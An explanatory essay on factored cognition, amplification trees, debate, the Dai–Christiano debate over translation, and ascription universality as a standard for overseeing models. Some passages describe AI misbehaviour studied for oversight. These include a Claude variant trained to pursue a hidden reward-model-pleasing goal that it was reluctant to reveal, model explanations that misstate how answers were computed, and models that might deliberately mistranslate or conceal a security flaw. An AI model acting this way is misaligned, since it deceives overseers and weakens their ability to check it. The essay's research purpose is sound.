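# Can factored cognition reach what a model knows only by intuition?

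## What factored cognition is, and what it means for a model to know something it cannot explain

Factored cognition is the proposal to solve hard problems by splitting them into small questions, which separate workers (people or language models) answer with little shared context. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Andreas Stuhlmüller of the non-profit Ought set it out in a series of talks in April and May 2018, building on earlier work by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. It was an open question how much thinking could be done this way. People and neural networks do many things well without being able to say how, and a method that relies on written questions and answers can use only what someone can write down.

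Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer can answer many questions in 15 minutes, but probably not one about a branch of physics she has never encountered. She could do far more if she could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each as able and willing as she is. Each copy has 15 minutes of its own, but she gets their answers immediately. Every copy can then have 100 copies too, and so on. The question is what this arrangement could and couldn't do.

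### The amplification tree

The basic unit of factored cognition is a workspace, a screen that shows one question to one worker. The worker can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask a subquestion. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different worker, who has the same options. The questions and answers form a tree, called the amplification tree. Each worker's task is a node, and a node with no subquestions is a leaf.

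Workers have about 15 minutes and see only the parts of each other's work that reach them in a question or an answer. Stuhlmüller wanted both restrictions so that nobody would build up, over days, an understanding that exists only in her own head. A worker who waited for subanswers would gain extra time to think, so Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* favors passing the half-finished workspace to somebody new each time an answer comes back. Several people may then work on a single node, each relying on the notes left by the previous one.

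The same document works through a multiplication, 351 × 5019. Four nodes are enough:

| Node | Question on the screen | Subquestions | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | What is 351 × 5019? | the three below | 1,761,669 |
| Leaf | What is 300 × 5019? | none | 1,505,700 |
| Leaf | What is 50 × 5019? | none | 250,950 |
| Leaf | What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019? | none | 1,761,669 |

The root worker needs no help with 1 × 5019, so she includes 5019 directly in the final sum. The worker who multiplies 50 by 5019 doesn't know that the larger problem involves 351. If 300 × 5019 were too hard to do in one sitting, its worker could ask for 3 × 5019 and append two zeros to the reply, which would add a level to the tree.

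Each workspace has a budget of calls to further workers, which limits the growth. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of her budget can go toward answering it, and the calls used are subtracted from her total.

A novel is too long to paste into a question or read in 15 minutes, so workers use pointers for large objects. A pointer is a label that stands for something stored elsewhere. A worker can pass it on unopened, or open it to see a small piece of the object, which may contain further pointers. To summarise a book, she opens the first pointer and finds a sentence and a pointer to the rest. The multiplication can use pointers too, so a worker who sees "What is #1 × #2?" can pass both numbers on without looking at either.

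A tree with subquestions and pointers can carry out any computer program, because each worker can perform one step of a very simple computer and pass on the memory. Stuhlmüller concluded that when a tree fails at a problem, it is because the workers failed to find the right program by combining short tasks, not because the tree couldn't run it. The workers can also use the tree to search for that program. A worker can first ask which approach to take, then ask others to apply it, giving the first question as much budget as the second. He thought asking for an approach first was essential for hard problems, because no worker can rely on seeing a good way to split the problem at a glance.

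### From a slow tree to a fast model

This is an absurd way to multiply numbers, but it is attractive as a way to supervise AI. Ordinary training rewards a network for good results without dictating how it reasons, so engineers can see what the system does but have to guess at its goals. In a tree, any bad outcome would have to come from steps that people had individually endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this far from a guarantee but a better starting point. His caution is fair. Ought points out that the whole can go wrong even when every worker acts sensibly on what she sees, because nobody sees the whole.

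If every node asks two questions, the tree doubles with each level, and thirty levels take about a billion workers, too many to be practical. The proposed solution is distillation, which trains a fast model to give the answers that the slow tree would give. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a loop that never builds the large tree. A human splits a question, copies of the current model answer the parts, and the human combines their answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer in one step. At first the model answers at random, so the human can answer only easy questions, by herself. Once the model has learned those, she can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns too. Each round in effect adds a level to the tree. Even if the copies are inefficient helpers, the model can keep learning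 as long as the human does a little better with them than one copy does alone.

In five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, the loop learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model used tens of millions of solved problems. But as Christiano and colleagues stress, a fixed algorithm did the splitting, so the experiment tested the training loop and not whether people can split the problems that matter.

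Distillation discards the tree and trains a model to copy its answers. The model need not copy the steps, and may well learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often wasteful. But it also means that a method for making reasoning explicit produces a network whose reasoning is not explicit. In notes he added to the talk, Stuhlmüller therefore listed inspecting the network's internals as a separate ingredient, to verify that the copy is faithful.

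Christiano calls the ideal that this loop approximates HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a human has a machine that answers each question exactly as she would answer it if she had the machine. This amounts to an amplification tree with a human at every node and no limit on its size. Nobody can build such a tree, but the idea is useful because it separates the question of whether the ideal tree would give good answers from the question of whether training can get anywhere near it.

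*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a closely related method, debate, in the same year. Two models argue for opposing answers in short statements, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. The judge sees only the one path that the debaters choose through the tree of possible arguments. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half again, and so on, until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others.

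### The factored cognition hypothesis

The most exact statement of what all this would need is in Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*. Write H for a well-motivated worker with 15 minutes. Let f be a procedure that takes a task x and may call on H up to n times, and let g be any other way of solving the task. The hypothesis is then:

*There is a simple f such that, for every task x and every rival method g, some number n makes f(x, n) at least as good a solution as the one g gives.*

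The order of the clauses matters. The same f must work for all tasks, so nobody may design a new organisation for each problem. Because n comes last and has no upper limit, needing a trillion workers would not refute the hypothesis, though it would be a strong objection to any plan to use it. Some versions of the hypothesis are looser. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), for example, credits Stuhlmüller with the claim that tasks can be split into small and mostly independent subtasks. That claim is much weaker, since a task may split neatly and still be done worse than if someone had kept it whole.

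Ought did not consider even the exact version a well-defined technical question, because judging which of two solutions is better is a hard cognitive task, and because f or g might already contain the answers. It also thought it reasonable to expect the hypothesis to be false. If it were true, a simple procedure and a supply of 15-minute workers would match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and any task that now takes years to learn would no longer require that learning. Ought kept the hypothesis as a target because aiming at it might turn up methods that scale a long way before reaching a limit. The talk also posed a more modest question, whether a tree can match what one person achieves by working over time, and proposed to test it on cases such as hard textbook exercises.

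### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

One of the rival methods g is the ordinary one of training a large network on a lot of data and then querying it. Such a network often predicts well, but neither it nor anyone else can give the steps behind a prediction. The term "opaque intuition" refers to this kind of knowledge. Stuhlmüller saw the human counterpart in fact-checkers, who seem to adjust "opaque internal models" as evidence comes in and to use rules of thumb that they find hard to put into words.

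A small machine example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model describes the school method and says that it carried the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them without such guidance.

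The mismatch extends beyond arithmetic. A model explains its answer through a second computation that starts after the answer is given, and, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues, this computation need not use whatever produced the answer. Reading more of the model's explanations cannot settle whether it does, because an explanation that omits a cause looks the same whether or not that cause helped produce it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) asks whether training could make such explanations faithful. If it could, the model itself would be able to explain more of what it now knows only by intuition.

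A model may also fail to explain something because it is keeping it secret. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to please the flawed scoring models used in training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but Anthropic found signs of it in the model's internals. This reluctance suggests that the model could have stated the goal but held back, and better incentives for honesty might get it to answer. Those incentives would not help in the addition case, where even a perfectly honest model might say that it carried the 1. The two cases can look alike from outside because a direct question gets no true answer in either.

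The addition example no longer fully meets the strict definition, since researchers have now supplied some of the steps. Whether a computation is opaque therefore depends on the tools available, and current tools still leave most of a network unexplained. Anthropic reported that tracing prompts of a few dozen words took hours of human effort and captured only a fraction of the computation. This work has also been hard to automate. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had language models label the parts of about 200 traced additions, but only 12 of the 1,885 labels named anything like an arithmetic mechanism, and most named symbols in the text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) still called its own explanations incomplete, because nobody could compute the network's output from them without going back to the network.

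### Reproduce, check, uncover

Saying that a tree of small questions can "reach" such knowledge could mean at least three things. Reproducing the knowledge means getting an equally good answer without the model. Checking it means telling whether the model's answer is right. Uncovering it means learning what else the model's internal state implies. This division is not standard in the field, and the names are new here.

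The game of Go shows the difference between checking a model's answer, finding it without the model, and learning why it is right. AlphaZero plays Go far above human level, so no one much weaker can judge a move it proposes by looking. But Irving and colleagues observe that a second copy can answer with a countermove, the first can reply, and so on to the end of the game, when a novice can count the score. This is a good check if both copies play well, but it gives the novice no way to find the move without AlphaZero. A tree of novices could in principle find it by searching every continuation, but the search would be too large to carry out. The finished game also shows the novice only which side won, not what in the position made the move strong.

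For addition, by contrast, the four-node tree above easily reproduces and checks a sum, but its workers learn nothing about how a language model adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and proposed that the models add by a kind of rotation. Nobody would guess that from carrying digits, or foresee that in a model with Claude's two paths, a fault in the rough estimate might make the sum's size wrong but leave its last digit correct.

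How much of this a safe method needs depends on what the method is for. Reproducing good answers may be enough to make it useful, and the earliest dispute, over machine translation, was largely about that. An overseer needs more than good answers to catch a model acting on something it has not reported. Ascription universality, the condition Christiano proposed in 2019, sets this stronger requirement.

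## 2018: can short written tasks rebuild a learned skill such as translation?

In his 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller said he expected factored cognition to find it especially hard to solve problems that people usually solve only after learning new concepts over a long period. His example was an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. By then, a student has worked through many easier exercises and built up ideas and rules of thumb that suggest what to try. A worker with 15 minutes starts without these and can't build them up, because whatever she learns is lost when her time runs out, except for what she writes down.

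The workers would have to write down what the student keeps in her head. Stuhlmüller was not sure how to do this, but suggested starting with the text of the book. Workers would write detailed statements of what the relevant passages mean, using pointers for anything too long to show at once. Later workers could ask whether one of these statements implies another.

This looks a lot like the AI research of earlier decades, when programmers tried to write down knowledge and rules of reasoning by hand. Stuhlmüller acknowledged the resemblance and said Ought was trying to succeed where that research had failed. He was hopeful mainly because Ought could use far more computation. The old programs had to finish running on a real computer, but an amplification tree can be exponentially large because distillation avoids having to run it in full.

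Expense was only one of the old obstacles, however. Workers also needed rules for splitting up a task, which an unlimited budget doesn't supply. A worker who speaks a language can simply judge whether two sentences in it contradict each other, but that doesn't help with a language that no worker speaks. To cover such languages, the workers would have to calculate what a sentence means from the meanings of all the pairs of phrases in it, with little use of their own feel for language. Stuhlmüller thought that finding the right way to split this task would be much harder than doing it.

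### Why it settles little that a tree can run any program

A tree can run any program, and a neural network is a program, so in one sense a tree can translate. Suppose one unit in a translation network has inputs of 0.2 and 0.7, with weights of 1.5 and −0.4. One worker multiplies 0.2 by 1.5 and gets 0.30. Another multiplies 0.7 by −0.4 and gets −0.28. A third adds the two and gets 0.02, and a fourth would replace the sum with zero if it were negative. If people repeat this often enough, they will produce exactly the network's translation, without knowing either language or even that they are translating.

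This is worthless for safety. The workers still need the trained network, so they have not reproduced its skill. They have endorsed every multiplication without endorsing any reason for choosing one word over another. If the network had learned to mistranslate certain sentences on purpose, the workers would mistranslate them too. The question that matters is whether people can translate well using steps that make sense to them as steps in translating.

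### Giving up the translator's intuition

Wei Dai, an independent researcher and a persistent critic of Christiano's plans, proposed translation as a test case. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that it is a hard one. Someone who has seen many English phrases with their French translations may have learned to predict the French without any access to how she does it. If she can use the skill only by translating, she has no hope of splitting it into parts.

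Christiano proposes to split the task anyway and accept that the translations would get worse, because no translator would see a whole sentence. After enough splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary.

The translator isn't shown the sentence because a long text has room for what Christiano calls an "attack". This is a message that causes a worker to stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. A very short question may not have room for such an argument, and people can test short questions in advance. Christiano estimates that one person writing a question every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 a year, and that ten people who concentrated on suspicious questions could in effect check 100 million random ones. He would feel fairly safe relying on that many questions to contain no attack,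 and quite unsafe with 10³⁰.

His argument even gives a figure for how much context each subquestion must lose. He measures the complexity of a question Q as

*k*(Q) = −log *µ*(Q),

where *µ*(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who picks questions at random would come up with Q. Half of the time, this person picks a random question and then a random subquestion that arises in answering it. A subquestion therefore counts as simple if many different questions lead to it. If every question has N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as the parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. For 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, which means that each one must leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

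Christiano expected to replace this definition with a better one. But any version of the idea makes questions safer by removing context, and a translator needs context. A worker asked to translate the French word *avocat* can reply "lawyer" or "avocado", but can't tell which fits a sentence she hasn't seen.

This leaves an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. Christiano hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable. They would lack knowledge that individual people have, but they could learn to get it from outside sources such as dictionaries or human experts, and a trained model could then store the results.

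Dai suspected that the loss would extend beyond skills like French. To split up a request helpfully, a worker has to understand what the user means and judge what the user would want, and people can't fully explain how they do that either. The impoverished overseer would take requests too literally and wouldn't notice, because seeing that a sentence is ambiguous requires a good command of the language. And if the workers at the bottom do little more than carry out literal instructions, Dai could not see the advantage over training a model directly on the outside sources. Christiano hoped to find a starting set of questions that would get better at modelling users and spotting ambiguity as the tree grew, though he did not expect to find one that was already good at either.

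### The sentence about undisciplined children

Dai also posed a version of the problem that was harder to answer by lowering the standard. It assumed that each worker was an expert who translated better than any machine, and asked how a tree of such experts, each seeing only a fragment, could at least match the best machine translator. The only way Dai could think of was for the experts to act as "human transistors" and carry out the machine's calculations, ignoring everything they knew about words.

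Christiano replied that the workers didn't need to copy the machine. They could use a better method, and the fast model would learn to copy that. He suggested converting the text into a representation of its meaning, then converting that into the other language. Workers would ask whether a phrase is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, how people have used similar phrases in a database of sentences, and whether a proposed meaning fits those uses. Larger trees could represent meaning in finer detail, including connotations.

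Dai asked to see a worked example and chose a sentence for its subtle ambiguity. In it, "some of the undisciplined children in his class" are unable to sit still for longer than a few seconds. This may mean that only some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, or that the undisciplined children in general tended not to be able to.

In Christiano's sketch, the worker at the root considers every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, she asks for the most plausible meanings of the left and right parts, with a rating for each meaning. She then asks what each pair of meanings could mean together and how plausible the result is. If the cut comes after "class", workers might describe the left part as a noun phrase that picks out certain children and implies that they are undisciplined, and the right part as a verb phrase implying that its subject can't sit still for long.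 Together, these give a meaning for the whole sentence. Other workers rate that meaning by considering what would follow if it were true, whether the writer would have put it differently, and how likely anyone is to want to say it.

The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to cut it. If the workers treat each part the same way, down to single words, and never reuse an answer, a sentence of *n* words produces 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about the meaning of a phrase, or about 1.16 billion for this sentence. Storing the answers would greatly reduce the number, because 20 words contain only 210 runs of consecutive words. But the questions about plausibility need their own trees of questions, and Christiano described the whole process as exponentially slow.

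His sketch produced the reading in which only a portion of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. He thought the workers would have to go much deeper to find the other reading, perhaps by searching a very large database for this idiomatic use of "some of", or by working through similar meanings that a writer could have confused with the literal one. So the method worked better for grammar than for usage, which people mostly pick up by hearing and reading a language.

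Christiano's confidence came from a game in which one person names a task that seems impossible to split and the other suggests a way to split it. He had found it very hard to get stuck. This is some evidence that a next step is always available, but much weaker evidence that a billion such steps would produce a good translation. Nobody in the discussion worked through the whole tree of subtasks for even one sentence.

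### Harder to learn than translation itself

The method also has to produce something that a fast model can learn. Distillation happens after each round of splitting, so the model has to learn to answer every kind of subquestion as well as the original question. Christiano's approach to translation relies on explicit linguistics. Networks in 2018 could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but Dai knew of none that could learn to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that ability. If linguistics is harder to learn than translation, a model trained this way will fall behind ordinary ones, even if an unlimited tree of subquestions would translate perfectly.

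Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on his method. He said the tree may take an absurd amount of computing time, but learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. This seriously limits Stuhlmüller's reason for hope, because a tree that nobody runs in full can require unlimited computing time only if a model can easily learn every layer of it. Critics later turned the objection into a general argument that training takes fewer resources than explicit inquiry.

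Dai's clearest example was the task of predicting some property of a molecule. Workers who know quantum mechanics would try to simulate the molecule, which Dai thought would be much harder for a model to learn than predicting the one property. Workers who don't know quantum mechanics would first have to invent it. Christiano answered that the workers don't need quantum mechanics and should look for whatever pattern lets an ordinary trained system make the prediction. Sometimes this pattern would be a rule that happens to work but has no visible internal structure, and somebody would then have to argue that it is safe to rely on.

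Christiano concedes a lot in that reply. He had first said the workers could ignore how the machine translates and find a better method of their own. For molecules, he wanted them to find what the machine had found, including the parts nobody can explain.

### Learning from a bad translation

A network that translates badly can improve through gradient descent. Training compares its output with a correct translation, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody has to know which weights were at fault. Dai asked what the equivalent would be for a tree of short tasks, where the workers stay the same and no formula connects a mistake in the final sentence to any particular answer further down.

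William, another participant in the discussion, suggested giving the workers a store of background notes that they could revise after feedback. To find the source of a mistake, they would start with a word they knew was wrong, look at the task that produced it, check which of its inputs was wrong, and trace that input back in the same way.

This is how a programmer would debug a translation program, but Dai pointed out that the programmer has an advantage because she knows the language and can see when an intermediate result is odd. The workers gave up that kind of judgement when they split the task. Dai also described a mistake with no obvious source. A sentence might have two possible meanings where the other language forces a choice. The tree chooses wrongly if one large subtree rates the wrong meaning as more likely than another rates the right one. Many small judgements go into each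 rating, and perhaps none of them is plainly false.

William then described something closer to gradient descent. The workers would begin at the root, where they know the right answer, and ask how each subanswer would have to change to make the result more correct. They would then repeat this down the tree. If several subanswers might have caused the error, they could adjust all of them and leave remaining errors to later passes. One pass visits each node once, so it takes about as much work as running the tree did. William thought that people who understood a step might even correct it better than a gradient would. He conceded that this could be harder with words than with numbers. A weight can move from 0.30 to 0.31, but there is often no small step from one meaning to another, and trying combinations of changes quickly becomes too much work.

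When something went wrong, Christiano planned to add the case to a database of experience and trust the workers to use it well, rather than repair trees like this. William illustrated the idea with a vase. A worker looks up vases, finds nothing, and makes a decision that gets one broken. The next time, a worker finds a note that vases are breakable and takes more care. The difficulty is working out that the first worker had needed this note, when nobody understands more than a small part of the original decision.

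A cruder solution would be to try many trees and keep the one that translates best. Christiano called this "scary business", because it brings back all the usual problems of machine learning. He accepted that some trial and error is unavoidable. For example, people who can see only the inputs and outputs of a random circuit of 20 logic gates eventually have to guess and check to work out what the circuit is.

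Dai's case is strongest here. Gradient descent lets a network learn many small facts about usage that nobody has identified. A tree must either do without these facts or find them through a search that selects for results. But the purpose of the tree was to avoid relying on a process that selects for results alone.

Adding workers doesn't help with mistakes they all share. William proposed asking each question several times with different approaches, which works if the mistakes are independent. But Dai asked what would happen if linguistics as a whole were wrong about something, or if the workers lacked a concept such as implicature, what a speaker suggests without stating it. For example, someone who says that "some of the children" were noisy usually suggests that others were not. William agreed that repetition wouldn't fix this, and that recovering in the middle of a task might mean reinventing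 the field. He thought feedback on the finished translation might still reveal the mistake.

Dai objected that workers who can reinvent missing concepts in linguistics can presumably do science in general. No failure at a particular task could then count against the tree, because its defenders could always say that the workers would eventually invent whatever the task required. Christiano did not use this defense. He replied that an ordinary trained system manages without doing science, and that his method should use whatever mechanism that system uses. He did not have a procedure for finding the mechanism, and the exchange ended without one.

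### Translating from a grammar book

Ought soon began experiments with people, but on tasks other than translation. The closest evidence on translation comes from later work that tested whether a language model can translate an unfamiliar language from a written description of it. The later work used one model reading rules rather than a tree of people, but it bears on whether written rules can replace a skill learned from examples.

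Tanzer and colleagues (2024) used Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that has almost no written texts but has a detailed reference grammar. They gave language models various combinations of word lists, excerpts from the grammar and translated examples, and tested them on 100 pairs of English and Kalamang sentences. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) report in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models had some success but did not match a person who spoke no Kalamang and used the same materials. The person's result is encouraging for Christiano because it means the book contains more of the skill than those models extracted. But one person had access to the whole book, which factored cognition rules out.

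A grammar book contains translated examples as well as explanations, so Aycock and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They found that the explanations had no significant advantage over the examples, and that the models relied mainly on the examples. If so, the models were learning the new language from pairs of sentences, much as networks always had, and this would support Dai.

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, suspected that removing the examples from a book might simply confuse a model. They also wanted languages that could not have been in any model's training data, so they put French and Latin through a cipher that disguises the words but keeps the grammatical patterns. In French, for instance, the plural of *cheval* (horse) is *chevaux*. In one of the ciphered languages, *jeugzorc* becomes *jeugzorvàt*, and a model can get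 this right only by finding and applying the rule for that type of noun.

The test covered 14 grammatical features, with 100 items for each, and every item had its own cipher. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It always received the dictionary entries it needed. In some versions it also received the examples from the relevant part of the grammar, and in others the full excerpt, with explanations and examples together. Marmonier and colleagues then gave the model extra training on about 5,000 items, most of which included written-out reasoning, and tested it again. The training used ciphered French only. These are the average percentages of correct translations when the model could reason in writing before it answered:

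| Direction and model | Dictionary only | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary and grammar excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the new language, before extra training | 0.0 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Into the new language, after extra training | 0.0 | 1.4 | 62.9 |
| Into English, before extra training | 2.4 | 22.8 | 32.4 |
| Into English, after extra training | 7.1 | 27.1 | 61.4 |

The explanations clearly helped, contrary to what Aycock and colleagues had found. Before the extra training, though, they helped mostly with simple rules. The model formed 66% of plain plural nouns correctly, but only 3% of phrases that also required a feminine adjective, and it never got past participle agreement right.

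After the extra training, the model scored between 76% and 98% on every feature of ciphered French when translating into the new language. On ciphered Latin it still scored between 0% and 3%. It had become good at applying the kind of grammar rules it had practised, but had not learned to use a grammar book in general. This is close to what Dai had predicted. Applying linguistics is a skill that a model has to learn separately.

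They also found that practice on easy rules did not carry over to harder ones, which bears on the plan to train a model on gradually harder questions. They taught the French features in seven lessons, from simple to complex, and tested the model after each one. After five lessons it still got none of the past participles right, and after a sixth lesson, on that rule, it got 48%. Christiano's loop would give the model more help, since somebody would split each hard question into easier ones before the model tried to learn the answer.

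Petty and colleagues removed the examples. They generated pairs of artificial languages from formal grammars in which each rule states how to build the same phrase in both languages. A rule might put the verb before its object in one language and after it in the other, as with English and Japanese. The model received all the rules, including the vocabulary, and a sentence to translate. The grammars ranged from 25 rules to nearly 10,000, and the sentences from 3 words to 50.

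OpenAI's GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, so a capable model can translate from rules alone. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need, and it fell noticeably on sentences of more than 20 words. Differences in word order had little effect on accuracy. The model's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, copying a word without translating it, and leaving words out.

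A tree might well prevent mistakes like these, because a worker can reliably look up one word however long the sentence is. Petty and colleagues think the main difficulty is applying many rules correctly over many steps, which is the difficulty that splitting a task is meant to remove. None of these experiments split the task, so the drop in accuracy on longer sentences is only weak evidence against Christiano's method.

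The artificial languages are also much simpler than real ones. Each word has a fixed counterpart in the other language, and a sentence almost never depends on what the speaker probably meant. For this reason, Petty and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on one part of translation. By contrast, the sentence about the undisciplined children was hard because a worker could apply every grammar rule correctly and still not know which of its two meanings to translate.

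## 2019: must the tree know everything the model knows?

A tree that translates as well as a network may still know less than the network. Suppose a network translates a letter, and some of its word choices depend on signs that the writer is only pretending to be a native speaker. Workers who did the network's multiplications by hand would produce the same translation without learning whether the writer was a native speaker.

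In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano gave a tentative definition of how much the tree would have to know to oversee such a network. He called the condition ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system meets it if the system is better informed than any simple enough computation, however one reasonably ascribes beliefs to that computation. He thought the safety of his training scheme largely depended on whether HCH, the ideal tree of humans, meets this condition.

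### What a computation believes

We can find out what the tree believes by asking it. If it answers that there are probably infinitely many twin primes but that it's hard to be sure, that is its belief. This method wouldn't work on a liar, or on someone who speaks only Spanish, but it counts exactly the knowledge that the tree can pass on to its users.

Nobody can rely on a trained model to report what it knows, so Christiano allows many other ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation. One could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one turn's advantage). One could also say that a program knows 113,327 is prime if it outputs 1 when given that number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime. Christiano wasn't sure that this can be made precise, because 113,327 is necessarily prime. One can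 also ascribe beliefs to part of a program, or ascribe one set of beliefs to a bilingual system in English and another in Spanish.

Christiano requires the tree to compete with the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe, without picking out one method as correct. A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. It would be cheating, for example, to look up tomorrow's weather and then ascribe the forecast to a thermostat. Christiano called this the least formal part of his definition. One commenter objected that behaviour alone can't show what an imperfectly rational agent believes. Another asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied to the second that he did not assume there was a fact of the matter. One may even ascribe to the program beliefs about which sums please God, but nothing the program does would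 make those beliefs accurate, so the tree can easily compete with them.

### Being better informed

Being better informed cannot guarantee a more accurate belief about everything. Suppose a die has landed on 2. Someone who knows nothing about the roll gives a 6 one chance in six. Someone who has learned that the number is even gives it one chance in three, which is further from the truth.

Christiano therefore judges the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of an outsider. Write E for what the outsider expects, E₁ for what the tree expects and E₂ for what the model expects, under some way of ascribing beliefs to it. The tree dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ,

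E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Here Φ(E₁, E₂) is some information about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is the outsider's estimate of X once she has that information, and the right side is what she then expects the tree's estimate to be. The two must be equal, so nothing she could learn about the two sets of beliefs would let her improve on the tree's answer.

Suppose the tree gives a 70% chance of rain and the model gives 90%. If the outsider hears both figures and still puts the chance at 70%, the equation holds in this case. If she moves to 80%, she thinks the model has information that the tree lacks. The tree doesn't have to agree with the model. It may account for the model's reliance on a faulty barometer, and then the outsider has no reason to move. She may also hear something vaguer, such as that the model is more confident of rain than the tree is. If she then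 thinks the tree's figure is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, her own estimate has to be 70% for the equation to hold.

The property must be simple to state and must not depend on exact values. This is meant to avoid paradoxes about quantities that depend on the tree's own answer, such as one that equals 1 if the tree's estimate of it is below one half and 0 otherwise. Christiano was not certain this was the right condition, but thought it was roughly what he wanted.

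### Whose trust counts

Because the outsider has to trust the tree on everything, the tree must know everything she knows. If she thinks of a random number, the tree fails unless it knows the number too. A commenter suggested requiring only that the outsider learn nothing more about X from Φ once she has heard the tree's estimate of X. Christiano showed that this fails too. Suppose the tree and the model both know that the first box holds 10 coins and the second holds 30, but only the outsider knows that X is the number of coins in the second box. The tree doesn't know which box X refers to, so it estimates 20. When the outsider learns what the model believes about each box, she changes her estimate to 30. The tree therefore fails the test even though it knows everything the model knows.

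This causes trouble for the impoverished overseer, who sees only very short questions. A tree of such workers lacks any knowledge that a person can use only when she sees a lot at once, so it can't be universal from the viewpoint of anyone who has that knowledge. One could judge the tree from an equally impoverished viewpoint, but Christiano's critics asked why anybody should trust that. He answered, as an example, that if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do good, you should be fairly happy with it, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He also said that a good definition would never require this kind of argument, and blamed the problem on his own definition.

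Christiano defends requiring only that an outsider trust the tree, rather than that the tree really be better informed. He argues that people worry about AI because they have a reason to expect harm, and that this condition would remove that reason. Suppose a model proposes a computer design with a hidden weakness that would let an attacker take the computer over. If an attacker could exploit the weakness, a tree that dominates the model knows about it. A model might still fool the tree by luck, if it relies on an assumption that the tree considers implausible and that turns out to be true. But nobody would have had grounds to expect that in advance.

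### How large the tree may grow

No single tree can be better informed than every possible computation, so Christiano lets the tree grow with the computation it has to match. He hoped that if a tree with a budget of *n* could carry out some computation, a tree with a budget of *kn* would dominate that computation, where *k* is a constant such as 10. He compared this to a general-purpose computer, which can run any other computer's programs with a modest slowdown.

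In the idealized version, the tree gets only a larger budget and a perfect search. One tree rates every possible note by how informative it would be about the question, the search picks the best one, and a second tree uses that note to answer. Nobody could do this in practice, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible notes of just 100 letters and spaces. A practical version would replace the search with access to the model. The workers might consult the model's training data and use tools that partly reveal its internal workings, or the helpers might train alongside the model and share its weights.

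Christiano did not expect a practical version to be universal unless the idealized one was, and he thought none of his proposals would plausibly work without some further mechanism. So ascription universality is best read as a target. He based his view that HCH might reach it on a few imagined models.

### A model that works cannot be ignored

The condition requires the tree to match the model's beliefs only where the outsider has reason to think they are accurate. Training can provide that reason even if nobody understands how the model reasons. Suppose a computation searches through many simple programs, keeps one that labels past photographs correctly, and runs it on a new photograph. If the program recognises dogs by a certain curve, its past success is evidence that the curve is in the new photograph. The tree would then have to know about the curve, and about everything else that the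 program's methods imply about the scene.

Christiano worked through several kinds of program that such a search might find. The easiest for a tree to handle is one that makes deductions from rules, such as the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Workers who can see the training data can test this rule. Suppose they start by giving it a 1% chance of being true, and what happened in each of ten past card games is twice as likely if the rule is true as if it is false. The odds then rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. The workers now have their own reason to believe the rule and can make the same deductions from it.

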